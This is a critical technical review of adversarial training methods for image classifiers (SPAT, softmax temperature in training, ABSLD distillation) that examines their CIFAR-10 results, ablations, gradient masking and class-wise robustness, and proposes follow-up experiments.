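The weight update then minimises L_acc + 6 · L_rob. As in TRADES, the attack starts from small random noise and ignores the true label. The multipliers can affect the perturbed images only indirectly, through the network's learned weights. So although Hou and colleagues derive SPAT from the gradient of an untargeted cross-entropy attack, it doesn't train against that attack.

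The second part of L_rob, the consistency term, squares each class's contribution to the KL divergence before summing. Hou and colleagues want a perturbed image to keep the same similar and dissimilar classes as the clean one, and they argue that KL divergence doesn't enforce this. Squaring also stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling.

What the squaring does is easiest to see for small perturbations. If d_j is the change in the probability of class j, then

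KL ≈ ½ · Σ_j d_j² / f_j(x), while the consistency term ≈ Σ_j d_j²

KL divides each squared change by the class's clean probability, so a change in an unlikely class adds a lot to the divergence. The consistency term omits that division, so it puts more weight than KL does on classes that were already likely.

For example, suppose the clean probabilities are 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% truck, and an attacker can move 20 percentage points from cat to either of the other classes. Under KL alone, moving them to dog raises the loss to 0.089 and moving them to truck raises it to 0.155, so the attacker does better with truck. Under the full L_rob, the values are 0.095 and 0.093, so the attacker has no reason to prefer truck. Class similarity does therefore affect SPAT's attack, although no temperature is involved.

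### Results on CIFAR-10

Hou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs with 10-step attacks at ε = 8/255 and compared SPAT with six other defences. The table gives accuracy for three of the methods. MIM is PGD with momentum, and C&W is a margin attack run within the same perturbation limit.

| Test | TRADES | MART | SPAT | SPAT minus TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.12 | 83.08 | 84.08 | 1.96 |
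| FGSM | 56.49 | 60.19 | 61.71 | 5.22 |
| PGD-20 | 51.82 | 54.87 | 58.33 | 6.51 |
| PGD-100 | 50.21 | 52.97 | 58.11 | 7.90 |
| MIM, 20 steps | 51.25 | 53.91 | 58.93 | 7.68 |
| FAB | 48.21 | 48.62 | 48.54 | 0.33 |
| C&W | 49.96 | 51.23 | 50.60 | 0.64 |
| AutoAttack | 47.32 | 47.87 | 48.09 | 0.77 |

SPAT leads TRADES by 5 to 8 points under the first four attacks and by less than 1 point under the last three. It leads MART by 3.5 points under PGD-20 and by 0.2 under AutoAttack. It also has higher clean accuracy than either.

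Hou and colleagues averaged four runs and reported a standard deviation typically below 0.5 points, so the 0.77-point lead over TRADES may be real, but the 0.2-point lead over MART could easily be chance. The table also has at least one oddity of about this size, with standard adversarial training scoring 45.73% under PGD-100 and 46.90% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack.

On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the pattern is less clear. With s = 9, SPAT reached 60.44% under PGD-100, compared with 54.88% for TRADES, but it fell behind under C&W, with 55.60% to TRADES's 56.18%. Under AutoAttack, SPAT reached 54.92% and TRADES 53.40%, a gain of 1.5 points, twice that on the smaller network. Hou and colleagues copied the TRADES figures from another paper, so differences in training could account for the small gaps under C&W and AutoAttack.

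### How much the similarity scaling contributes

SPAT normalises the last layer, scales the logits by similarity and adds the consistency term. The ablation experiments switch these changes on and off, again with ResNet-18. The first row is TRADES and the last is full SPAT.

| Last layer | Similarity scaling | Consistency term | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | 82.12 | 51.82 |
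| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | 82.86 | 53.55 |
| Normalised | No | No | 83.33 | 54.58 |
| Normalised | Yes | No | 84.01 | 56.14 |
| Normalised | No | Yes | 82.49 | 58.74 |
| Normalised | Yes | Yes | 84.26 | 59.56 |

The similarity scaling adds 1.6 points under PGD-20 when the consistency term is absent (54.58% to 56.14%) and 0.8 points when it is present. It also raises clean accuracy by 0.7 and 1.8 points. The consistency term adds more than the temperatures do, at 3.4 to 4.2 points. The network still reached 58.32% with the KL part of L_rob removed.

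Normalisation may matter most. With an ordinary last layer, the scaling and the consistency term together add only 1.7 points to TRADES, and normalising that layer adds another 6.0. Those 6.0 points are the most suspect, because in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, adding Pang and colleagues' hypersphere embedding to TRADES brought a similar gain under PGD-20 that disappeared under AutoAttack.

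Noise is another reason to doubt that the similarity scaling accounts for even the 1.6 points. An earlier master's thesis, *Adversarial Training for Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, 2022), reports full SPAT at 59.56% under PGD-20 and 48.33% under AutoAttack. The published paper's main table has 58.33% and 48.09%, but its ablation table keeps the thesis's 59.56%. The paper's two tables therefore differ by 1.2 points for what seems to be the same method, which is about as much as the scaling is supposed to contribute.

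The other problem is that the control doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of a higher average temperature. The unscaled version sets all multipliers to 1. (The paper has 0, presumably a misprint, since the loss would then be the same for every image.) SPAT's multipliers are mostly well below 1, so they raise the average temperature as well as making it depend on similarity. A fairer control would use one constant multiplier of perhaps 0.5 for every class. If that gave the same 1.6-point difference, similarity would not be the cause. Varying b from 0 to 0.6 moved accuracy under PGD-20 only between 57.6% and 59.6%, but this doesn't separate the two effects either, because b changes both the average multiplier and the relative differences between classes.

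All the ablation results use PGD-20. Nobody can tell from them which component, if any, produces the 0.77 points that remain under AutoAttack.

### Why the gain shrinks under AutoAttack

SPAT's accuracy falls by 10.2 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, compared with 4.5 for TRADES. Tian and colleagues found a drop of similar size for hypersphere embedding when they sharpened PGD to T = 0.02. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowers SPAT's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 for TRADES, which is another sign that PGD is not attacking SPAT effectively. GAIRAT was also insensitive to extra steps, and in Hou and colleagues' own table its accuracy falls from 54.85% under PGD-20 to 35.90% under AutoAttack.

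The direction of the attack is again the most likely explanation. With s = 5, SPAT's logits are close together, as they are in hypersphere embedding, so PGD at T = 1 pushes examples toward many wrong classes at once. SPAT probably also makes the wrong-class logits more equal, because its loss pushes down hardest on the wrong class with the highest cosine.

Xuan and colleagues, who include one of SPAT's authors, note that FAB and the DLR loss in AutoAttack each target a single wrong class, though they are usually called untargeted. C&W also targets the wrong class with the highest logit. So SPAT keeps its advantage under all four attacks that spread their push across the wrong classes, but loses nearly all of it under those that target one.

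This fits poorly with the theory behind SPAT. If the method made networks better at separating similar classes, it should help most against attacks that target the most similar class, but it helps least against those. Even if SPAT defends against one family of attacks, an attacker can use the other, so its robustness should be judged by the lower figure.

Small logits can't fully explain the measured gain in robustness, however. When Hou and colleagues raised s from 1 to 10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 49.5% to 61.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 81.2%. If PGD were failing only because the logits spanned a narrow range, the network with s = 1 should have looked the most robust, but it looked the least. But s also affects training. If it also scales the probabilities in the robustness loss, a small s makes them nearly flat, so the loss hardly changes under attack and the network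 gets little robust training. Hou and colleagues didn't attack the finished networks at a range of temperatures, which would show how much of the gain is real.

### Dogs, cats and the missing class results

The only evidence on particular classes is one pair of charts. Under PGD-20, an ordinarily trained network labelled over 40% of dog images as cats, compared with 30.6% for a SPAT network. Hou and colleagues present this as SPAT reducing confusion between similar classes.

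The 40% comes from a network with no adversarial training. Such a network gets almost everything wrong under this attack, so the 40% is roughly cat's share of all its errors on dogs. A SPAT network classifies many dogs correctly, and any method that does so will misclassify fewer of them as cats. The comparable figure for SPAT is 30.6% divided by its total error on dogs, which the paper doesn't give. In Tian and colleagues' measurements, TRADES misclassified 56% of dogs under PGD. If SPAT did about the same, cat's share of the errors would rise to 55%. It would be below 40% only if SPAT misclassified more than three quarters of all dogs.

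Comparing SPAT with another adversarially trained network would be useful. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) includes a confusion table for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training under the same attack, and the network still confuses similar classes most often. Adversarial training alone evidently doesn't remove this pattern, but no published table shows whether SPAT reduces it further.

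The paper, its appendix and the SPAT chapter of Hou's thesis don't report accuracy for each class, so SPAT's worst-class robust accuracy is unknown. Because SPAT's average gain under AutoAttack is so small, robust accuracy on cats could have risen or fallen by several points without anyone noticing.

There is no strong reason to expect SPAT to help the weaker class of a pair. It pushes cat images away from the dog vector and dog images away from the cat vector by the same rule, which doesn't obviously move the boundary in favour of cats. Tian and colleagues moved the boundary in favour of cats by weakening the robustness term for dogs alone. *DAFA* (2024) also attributes the weakness of hard classes to the classes similar to them, but concludes that training should hold those neighbouring classes back.

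Separating similar classes could do some harm. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, find that features shared by several classes are typically useful for robust classification, and that a network learns more of them early in adversarial training, until its robustness peaks. Fur, for example, distinguishes cats and dogs from trucks but not from each other. A loss that concentrates on the difference between cats and dogs rewards the network less for using fur. These findings aren't directly about SPAT, and SPAT's effect on shared features is an open question.

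### Setting the attack's temperature from similarity

Hou and colleagues left "true" untargeted attacks, whose perturbations would be less predictable, to future work. A high temperature already provides one version of such an attack. Schwinn and colleagues had tried another in 2021 for testing trained networks. They observed that untargeted attacks mostly produce errors in a few classes, so they added random noise to the logits at every step to steer the attack in other directions.

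Nobody seems to have published a training attack whose temperature depends on how similar the classes are, so there is no worst-class result for one. Several newer methods each use part of the idea.

*TeMo* (2026) also derives temperatures from similarity, in contrastive learning on images and text. It rescales the cosine of each pair to ½(1 + cos θ), which lies between 0 and 1, and maps that to a temperature that rises with similarity from a set minimum to a set maximum. Training starts with the ordinary contrastive loss and gradually introduces the new one. SPAT does the opposite for wrong classes, giving more similar ones lower temperatures, but its true-class temperature rises with similarity, as TeMo's does for correct matches. Neither method uses its temperature in an attack.

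*E-SMAD* (2026) sets a separate temperature for each class without using class similarity. It trains several student networks on one teacher's outputs and gives every student the same list of temperatures in a different order. For a cat image, one student might thus get a soft target and another a sharp one. This is meant to make the students' errors differ, so that their combined prediction is harder to attack.

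The nearest method that changes the attack itself is *FERD*, which trains a small student network to copy a robust teacher without access to the original training images. It makes perturbed images by maximising

KL( f(x), f(x′) ) − γ · KL( U, f(x′) )

where f is the teacher, U gives every class the same probability and γ sets the strength of the second part. That part lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above 1/C and raises the others. In a ten-class problem, it starts to push dog back down once dog passes 10%. A high temperature only stops favouring dog, whereas this attack can actively steer away from it.

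With the small network MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, *FERD* improved worst-class robust accuracy over earlier methods of its kind by 6.4 points under AutoAttack and 15.1 under FGSM. But it also generates more training images for weak classes and changes how it generates them, so these gains come from the whole method. Other methods use similarity or confusion between classes without changing the temperature. FAIR-TAT, described by Medi and colleagues, for instance, picks targets for its training attacks from the classes a network tends to confuse.

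Using SPAT's own multipliers in such an attack would be a natural first choice, but would change the attack only slightly. In the cat example, dog has 82% of the weight given to wrong classes under the ordinary loss. Adding the multipliers to the attack, and holding them fixed while taking the gradient, would raise this to 85%. A single temperature of about 0.86 has the same effect. At T = 0.2, which Tian and colleagues used against TRADES, dog would get 99.9%.

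## One temperature in the training loss: the 2025 experiments

SPAT sets a different temperature for each class in each image. It is simpler to use one temperature, T, for every class and image throughout training. In 2025, Xuan and colleagues tried values of T from 0.1 to 100, mostly in ordinary training but also in one small adversarial training experiment.

### What a high temperature evens out

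Their argument starts from the gradients of the last layer. Let h be the network's internal description of an image from class y, and W_j the vector for class j. Cross-entropy at temperature T gives

∂L/∂W_y = −(1/T) · (1 − p_y) · h

∂L/∂W_j = (1/T) · p_j · h, for j ≠ y

∂L/∂h = (1/T) · [ Σ_{j≠y} p_j W_j − (1 − p_y) W_y ]

Training moves against these gradients, so it pulls W_y towards h, pushes the other class vectors away from h, and pushes h away from each wrong class in proportion to p_j. A low T therefore concentrates learning on the most similar wrong class and on misclassified images, while a high T spreads it more evenly across classes and images.

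Two passages in the paper contradict this. One is the sentence that credits low temperatures with more even learning. The other says that networks trained at a small T have no clearly closest wrong class, although the paper's own measurements show the wrong classes becoming more evenly spaced as T rises. Co-author Yang's thesis on the same experiments has "large" instead of "small" in that second passage, which agrees with the equations.

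At T = 1, hard classes get extra weight because they contain more misclassified images. A high T weights images more equally, which removes much of that extra weight. On this argument alone, a high T should widen the accuracy gap between classes, if it has any effect.

The evening-out may also fade during training, because the weights depend on z / T and the network can enlarge its logits. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logits of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 at a high T grew rapidly compared with a baseline network's. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) found that z / T ended up at a similar size in most of its CIFAR-10 networks, whatever the value of T. A network trained at T = 50 may therefore come to weight its images much as one trained at T = 1 does.

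If so, T matters mostly early in training. Xuan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the higher clean accuracy they found. They suggest that early features are poor, so concentrating on one wrong class can send the network in a bad direction.

### Ordinary training

Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images and then attacked it at T = 1 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Yang's thesis adds other attacks. In the table, APGD-CE is AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy, and C&W-L2 looks for a perturbation with a small total size instead of limiting the change to each colour value.

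| T in training | Clean | PGD-20 | APGD-CE | C&W | C&W-L2 | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 0 | 0 | 27.79 | 83.18 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 0 | 19.19 | 19.09 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 39.79 | 3.14 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 81.54 | 43.35 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 83.26 | 36.13 | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 95.15 | 94.29 | 84.63 | 35.43 | 0.53 | 2.95 |

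The paper reports only PGD-20 and C&W results. Against these attacks, raising T from 1 to 50 increases robust accuracy from 0% to 36% without any adversarial training. Clean accuracy also improves slightly. The paper's C&W figures for T = 70 and 100 match those Yang lists for T = 100 and 150, probably because of a copying error.

Square Attack rules this out, because it puts the true robust accuracy at T = 50 at no more than 0.63%. The 93.04% accuracy under PGD is almost entirely due to gradient masking. The 36.13% under C&W isn't reliable either, since C&W left 19.19% of images correctly classified at T = 1, where PGD left none.

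The cause is probably the mismatch between training and attack temperatures. Xuan and colleagues attacked at T = 1 to avoid weakening the gradient, but this weakens it on a network whose logits have grown to suit T = 50. If a typical lead were 4 at T = 1 and grew in proportion to temperature, it would be 40 at T = 10 and 120 at T = 30. The whole gradient rounds to zero once the lead passes about 88, which would fit the sudden jump in PGD accuracy between T = 10 and T = 30. Their charts of individual images also fit, since they show that PGD barely changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures.

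Their own explanation is that these networks have no closest wrong class, so PGD cannot find a good direction. They base this partly on the angles and distances between images and class vectors, after rescaling the distances to a common range. But the attack depends on differences between logits, and a small difference in angle can produce a large difference in logits when the vectors are long. Attacking the same networks at T = 50 would help separate the two explanations, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports this test.

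Xuan and colleagues concede that the networks don't withstand targeted attacks, because these attacks don't have to move towards every wrong class at once. An attacker can always choose a target, so this weakness alone means that the PGD figure doesn't measure robustness.

C&W-L2 depends on logit scale in the opposite way. It balances the size of the perturbation against the gap between logits, so larger logits shift the balance toward fooling the network. This probably explains why the attack looks so weak at T = 0.1 and so strong at T = 50.

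The pattern is similar on other networks in the thesis. A vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 at T = 50, kept 97.75% accuracy under PGD-20 and 2.62% under Square Attack. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.92% and 0.68%.

*E-SMAD*, published in November 2026, did not build on this work but found a similar split between attacks. It used a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the usual size. When the students' temperatures ranged from 2 to 11, FGSM fooled the combined CIFAR-10 network on 87.8% of the images the network had classified correctly, and BIM fooled it on 99.6%. BIM is much like PGD but usually lacks the random start. With temperatures from 20 to 29, the success rates of FGSM and BIM fell to 34.9% and 40.5%, but PGD still succeeded on 88.7% and C&W on 100%. Single students scored about the same, so combining them does not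 explain the drop. BIM and PGD had the same limit, step size and number of steps, so the large difference between their results is another sign of uninformative gradients near the original image.

### Adversarial training

For adversarial training, Xuan and colleagues used a loss with two terms:

L = CE( z(x) / T, y ) + CE( z(x′), y )

CE is cross-entropy, x is the clean image, and x′ is the perturbed image. The temperature T applies only to the clean image. The experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

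| T for the clean term | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.98 | 35.93 |
| 1 | 85.67 | 42.63 |
| 10 | 81.71 | 40.95 |
| 30 | 82.62 | 44.96 |
| 50 | 83.75 | 48.61 |
| 70 | 84.28 | 49.16 |
| 100 | 84.27 | 48.53 |

Accuracy under PGD-20 is 6.5 points higher at T = 70 than at T = 1, and clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Both accuracies are lower at T = 10 than at T = 1, although Xuan and colleagues describe robustness as increasing with temperature.

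Raising T also shrinks the gradient of the clean term while leaving the adversarial term at full strength, which may explain the gain better than softer probabilities do. If the true class leads nine equal wrong classes by 3 logits, the factor (1 − p_y) / T, which sets how strongly the clean image counts, is 0.31 at T = 1, 0.087 at T = 10 and 0.013 at T = 70. At T = 70 the clean term for this image is about 96% weaker than at T = 1, so training is close to the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only perturbed images.

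So the comparison may mostly be between training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images and training on perturbed images alone. The second should give higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, as it did here. The 49.16% is also not unusual for standard adversarial training, for which *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports 51.80% and Tian and colleagues measured 52.1%, though on different networks.

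The fading clean term doesn't explain the dip at T = 10. Perhaps the two terms conflict there, because the clean term still has more than a quarter of its strength and favors much larger logits than the adversarial term does. The dip could also be noise, since the paper reports no repeat runs for this table.

Gradient masking is less of a concern than in ordinary training, because the adversarial term always uses T = 1 and should keep the logits in a more normal range. But the table has no AutoAttack or even C&W results to confirm this.

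The experiment provides almost no evidence on class balance because the paper doesn't report accuracy for individual classes. An average gain of 6.5 points could mean 10.9 points on each of the six easy classes and nothing on the four hard ones, or 16.3 points on each of the hard classes and nothing on the easy ones. If the loss at T = 70 is close to standard adversarial training, the most likely result is the usual gap in accuracy between cars and cats.

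One result suggests indirectly that a high T could help if it applied to the perturbed images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong. In adversarial training, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and its robust accuracy on test images then fell quickly. In ordinary training the fall was slight. The paper concludes that the network was memorising the hard images, and reports that removing them from training improved robustness.

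A high T would give these hard images less weight without removing them. Hard images are not the same as hard classes, but cats probably have more hard images than cars do. Giving hard images less weight could reduce harmful memorisation, or it could leave the network with too little training on cats.

### Temperature and learning rate

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Temperature scales the gradient by 1/T, so a higher T makes each update smaller under plain gradient descent. The effect on the probabilities is smaller still, because a change in z changes z / T by only 1/T as much.

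Agarwala and colleagues combine these two factors into an effective learning rate of η / T². Early in training, while outputs still change almost linearly with the weights, networks with different temperatures learn the same way if they start with the same z / T and have the same effective rate. Xuan and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 at η = 0.1 for every temperature, so the effective rate was 10 at T = 0.1, 0.1 at T = 1 and 0.00004 at T = 50.

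Keeping η / T² constant matches training across temperatures only early on. Agarwala and colleagues searched for the best η at each temperature, using wide ResNets without batch normalisation (layers that rescale the network's internal signals), and found that it grew in proportion to T, not T². A fair comparison of temperatures therefore needs a separate search for η at each one.

The best temperature also varies widely between networks. Agarwala and colleagues found that the optimum for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about T = 0.1 for a wide ResNet with batch normalisation and about T = 100 for one without it. Xuan and colleagues found that training at T = 0.1 gave the worst clean accuracy and sometimes risked not converging. Too high a learning rate could well be the reason.

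Xuan and colleagues checked the effect of the learning rate in ordinary training by comparing T = 0.5, 1 and 50 at η = 0.1 and η = 0.01, using six runs with different random seeds. At the lower rate, the three temperatures learned at more similar speeds, but T = 50 still finished with the fewest errors, and all three did worse than at η = 0.1. They conclude that a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation. That seems reasonable for clean accuracy, but the check is narrow because it changes η by a factor of 10, whereas the effective rate differs by a factor of 10,000 between T = 0.5 and T = 50. They didn't repeat the check for adversarial training.

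In the 2025 experiments, changing the learning rate would not fix the problem, because it would rescale both terms of the adversarial loss, and the clean term needs its own correction. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) multiplies its loss by T to offset the smaller gradients. Hinton and colleagues multiplied by T² in distillation because the difference between the two softened distributions also shrinks as T rises. The difference between a softened prediction and a hard label doesn't shrink in this way, so a factor of T is enough.

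### An experiment on class balance

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the adversarial training experiment. The closest follow-up, *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (Hasegawa and Sakai, 2025), cites it but predicts the best T for clean accuracy. For networks with a batch normalisation layer just before the output, the basic formula is T = 0.7239 · √M − 4.706, where M is the number of values in h. This gives about 28 for a ResNet-50 (M = 2,048) and about 12 for a ResNet-18 (M = 512). There is no particular reason to expect these values to be best for robustness or balance, but they suggest a range to test.

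A test of whether high T narrows the gap between classes could use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the following training losses:

| Training loss | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Perturbed images only, T = 1 | Standard adversarial training, which the 2025 loss approaches at high T |
| The 2025 loss at T = 1, 10, 30 and 70 | Replication with results for each class |
| The same, with the clean term multiplied by T | Softer probabilities without the weaker clean term |
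| The 2025 loss at T = 1, with the clean term multiplied by 0.3, 0.1 or 0.04 | A weaker clean term without softer probabilities |
| Perturbed images only, at T = 0.5, 1, 10 and 30 | Effect of T on the images that matter most for robustness |

The multipliers in the fourth row roughly match the loss of strength at T = 10, 30 and 70 in the example above. If the networks in the fourth row had the same class-by-class results as those in the second row, the temperature would be working only by shrinking the clean term.

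The last row tests the idea most directly, but a training attack at T = 1 would start to fail as the logits grow. The attack should therefore divide the logits by a factor that keeps the typical lead about the same as in standard adversarial training. Part of the experiment should also fix the logit scale, as SPAT does, so that the network can't cancel the temperature.

Each setting needs its own search for η. The value should be chosen by average robust accuracy on separate validation images, because choosing by worst-class accuracy would favour runs that did well by chance. Five runs per setting would roughly indicate the noise. The test should measure every class under AutoAttack combined with PGD at a range of temperatures. Following *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, it should cover both the best network saved during training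 and the final one, since memorisation of hard images appears late.

CIFAR-100 would be a useful second dataset. Masarczyk and colleagues found that starting with small logits, which they treat as equivalent to a high T, reduced the number of independent directions in a ResNet-34's logits from 99 to 72 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the number stayed at 9 in every network. A high T might therefore make similar classes harder to separate when there are many of them. Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 is often 0%, so the average accuracy of the ten worst classes would be a better measure.

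The experiment in the last row of the table would also test the two arguments against each other. As T rises, accuracy on cats should fall if hard classes need the extra weight that T = 1 gives them, but rise, especially in the final network, if that weight mostly leads to memorisation.

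## ABSLD: a separate temperature for each class's soft labels

Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) applies temperature to the training labels and leaves the trained network's own probabilities at T = 1, whereas Xuan and colleagues apply a single temperature to those probabilities in the training loss. ABSLD's labels come from a second, larger network. Each class has its own temperature, which falls when the network in training does badly on that class. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added baselines and ablations. Both papers report worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack, unlike the work on SPAT and on a single training temperature.

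### Robust teachers and uneven students

In adversarial knowledge distillation, the large network, or teacher, has already been adversarially trained. The teacher receives the clean image, the small network, or student, receives an adversarially perturbed version, and the loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

ABSLD builds on a variant named RSLAD, which uses no hard labels at all. If t(x) is the teacher's vector of probabilities and s(x) the student's, the loss is

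L = α · KL( t(x), s(x′) ) + (1 − α) · KL( t(x), s(x) )

where α balances robustness against clean accuracy.

Students trained this way lose more robustness on hard classes than on easy ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness*, by Yue, Mou and colleagues, a ResNet-18 student trained with the original method, ARD, which keeps hard labels for clean images, kept 93% of its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack on cars but only 73% on cats. With RSLAD, it kept 95% and 90%. Larger students kept robustness more evenly across classes, so part of the problem is limited capacity. *FERD* also found that distillation widened the gap between classes, in students trained on equal numbers of synthetic images per class.

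Yue and colleagues' method, Fair-ARD, gives hard classes more weight in the loss. Like GAIRAT, it counts the PGD steps needed to fool the student, but it averages the count over each class. The class's weight is one over the square of that average, so a class that averages 4 steps gets four times the weight of one that averages 8. This raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.9% to 29.2% and left the average at 49.1%. Adding the same weighting to RSLAD raised its worst-class accuracy from 20.9% to 25.1%.

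Weighting whole classes also avoided most of GAIRAT's gradient masking. When Yue and colleagues weighted individual images instead, worst-class accuracy fell from 32.6% under PGD to 18.9% under AutoAttack. With class weights, it fell only from 33.2% to 29.2%.

### Sharper labels for cats and deer

Zhao and colleagues first ran a pilot experiment without a teacher. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and label smoothing, which takes a share γ of the probability from the true class and divides it equally among the other nine. In the control, γ was 0.2 for every class, so each label assigned 80% to the true class. In the test, γ was 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones, so cat labels assigned 95% to cat and car labels assigned 65% to car.

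These labels correspond to a modest range of temperatures. Logits that give the 80% label at T = 1 give the 95% label at T = 0.70 and the 65% label at T = 1.27.

| Robust accuracy under PGD | γ = 0.2 for all | γ = 0.05 hard, 0.35 easy |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Deer | 30.9 | 39.1 |
| Average of all ten classes | 52.12 | 52.36 |

Zhao and colleagues identify the two hardest classes only by number, as 4 and 5. These are cat and deer if the numbering starts at one, or deer and dog if it starts at zero. Starting at one fits better because the paper lists the harder classes as 3 to 6, which would then be bird, cat, deer and dog, the same four harder classes that Tian and colleagues found.

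In an earlier draft with the same title as the conference paper, Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023) explain that they picked the hard and easy classes from prior knowledge. If they picked the usual four hard and six easy classes, the average γ was 0.23, so a change in overall smoothness probably doesn't explain the result.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a sharper label means stronger supervision. More exactly, for a soft label q, the gradient changes the logit of class k in proportion to q_k − p_k, where p_k is the network's probability for that class, so the gradient reaches zero when the network's probabilities match the label. That happens at 95% confidence for a cat but at 65% for a frog, and above 65% the loss lowers the network's confidence in the frog label.

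Unequal labels also move the boundary between classes. Suppose the network can't tell certain perturbed cats from certain perturbed frogs. Its best prediction for these images is the average of their labels. If a share π of them are cats, it should assign cat a probability of 0.95π + 0.039(1 − π) and frog 0.006π + 0.65(1 − π). It then predicts cat whenever π is above 39%, whereas with equally sharp labels the threshold would be 50%. The sharper cat label moves this boundary as much as counting each cat about one and a half times would.

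Cats and dogs both have sharp labels, so the threshold between them stays at 50%. If this is the main mechanism, the cats' gain came mostly from the boundaries with easy classes such as frog, rather than from better separation from dogs. A confusion table for the two networks would show whether this is so, but Zhao and colleagues don't give one.

### The temperature update

ABSLD applies the same idea to a teacher's labels and sets the temperatures automatically. For an image of class y, the loss is

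L = α · KL( t(x; T′_y), s(x′) ) + (1 − α) · KL( t(x; T_y), s(x) )

which is RSLAD with a temperature for the teacher in each term. T′_y applies to the label for the perturbed image and T_y to the label for the clean one. The student's own temperature stays at 1, so its gradients don't shrink as the teacher's temperature rises, and the loss needs no T² correction.

The stated aim is to minimise this loss under the constraint that every class has the same risk:

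R_k = (1/C) · Σ_i R_i, for every class k

Here R_k is the student's average cross-entropy on perturbed images of class k, measured against the true label. Training doesn't enforce the constraint exactly. After each pass through the data, it moves the temperatures in a direction that should bring the risks closer together:

T′_k ← T′_k − η · (R_k − R̄) / max_i |R_i − R̄|

R̄ is the average risk over classes. The step size η starts at 0.1. Every temperature starts at 1 and must stay between 0.5 and 5. The temperatures for clean images follow the same rule, using the risks on clean images.

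The table shows one update for an invented three-class problem. The average risk is 1.3, and the largest deviation from it is 0.8.

| Class | Risk | Deviation | Change in T′ | New T′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.1 | +0.8 | −0.100 | 0.900 |
| Frog | 1.2 | −0.1 | +0.013 | 1.013 |
| Car | 0.6 | −0.7 | +0.088 | 1.088 |

If the teacher's logits for a cat picture are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, this update raises cat's share of the label from 70.5% to 73.3%. If cat stays the furthest from the average, its temperature reaches 0.5 after five updates, and its share rises to 87.9%. A temperature takes at least 40 updates to reach the upper limit.

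The deviations add up to zero, so the rule keeps the average temperature at 1 until some class reaches a limit. It keeps changing the temperatures unless the risks are exactly equal, and the temperature of the class furthest from the average always moves by the full η, however small the gap. If the same classes stay hard for all 300 epochs and η doesn't shrink much, the temperatures should drift to their limits. The limits are therefore an important setting, and Zhao and colleagues narrowed them to between 0.8 and 3 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.9 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. They don't report which temperatures the classes reached.

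A low temperature for cats may largely undo a bias in the teacher's labels. A robust teacher is less sure about cats than about frogs, so its labels for cats are smoother, which is the opposite of what the pilot results support. Suppose the nine wrong classes have equal logits, and the true class's logit is higher by 2 for a typical cat and by 5 for a typical frog. At T = 1, the labels give the true class a probability of 45% for the cat and 94% for the frog. By the averaging argument above, cats then count 0.42 times as much as frogs. Lowering the cats' temperature to 0.5 raises their 45% to 86% and makes the two classes count almost equally. This bias could also be one reason why students' robustness is less even across classes than their teachers'.

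The temperatures also affect the training attack, which chooses x′ to maximise KL( t(x; T′_y), s(x′) ). The attack raises the logit of any class to which the student gives more probability than the label does. At T′ = 5, the label for the frog in the example above gives frog only 23%. If the student gives frog 60%, the first step of the attack makes the student more confident in the right answer. At high temperatures, the perturbed images of easy classes may therefore not be adversarial. No ablation uses the temperatures only in the weight update, so their effect through the attack is unknown.

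### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 compares training on two sets of soft labels for a hard class and an easy class. In the first set, the true class gets probability p for examples of either class. In the second, it gets slightly more for the hard class, p + v₁, and slightly less for the easy class, p − v₂. All three probabilities are between 0.5 and 1. If the hard class still has the higher risk after training on the second set, the gap in risk between the classes is smaller than after training on the first.

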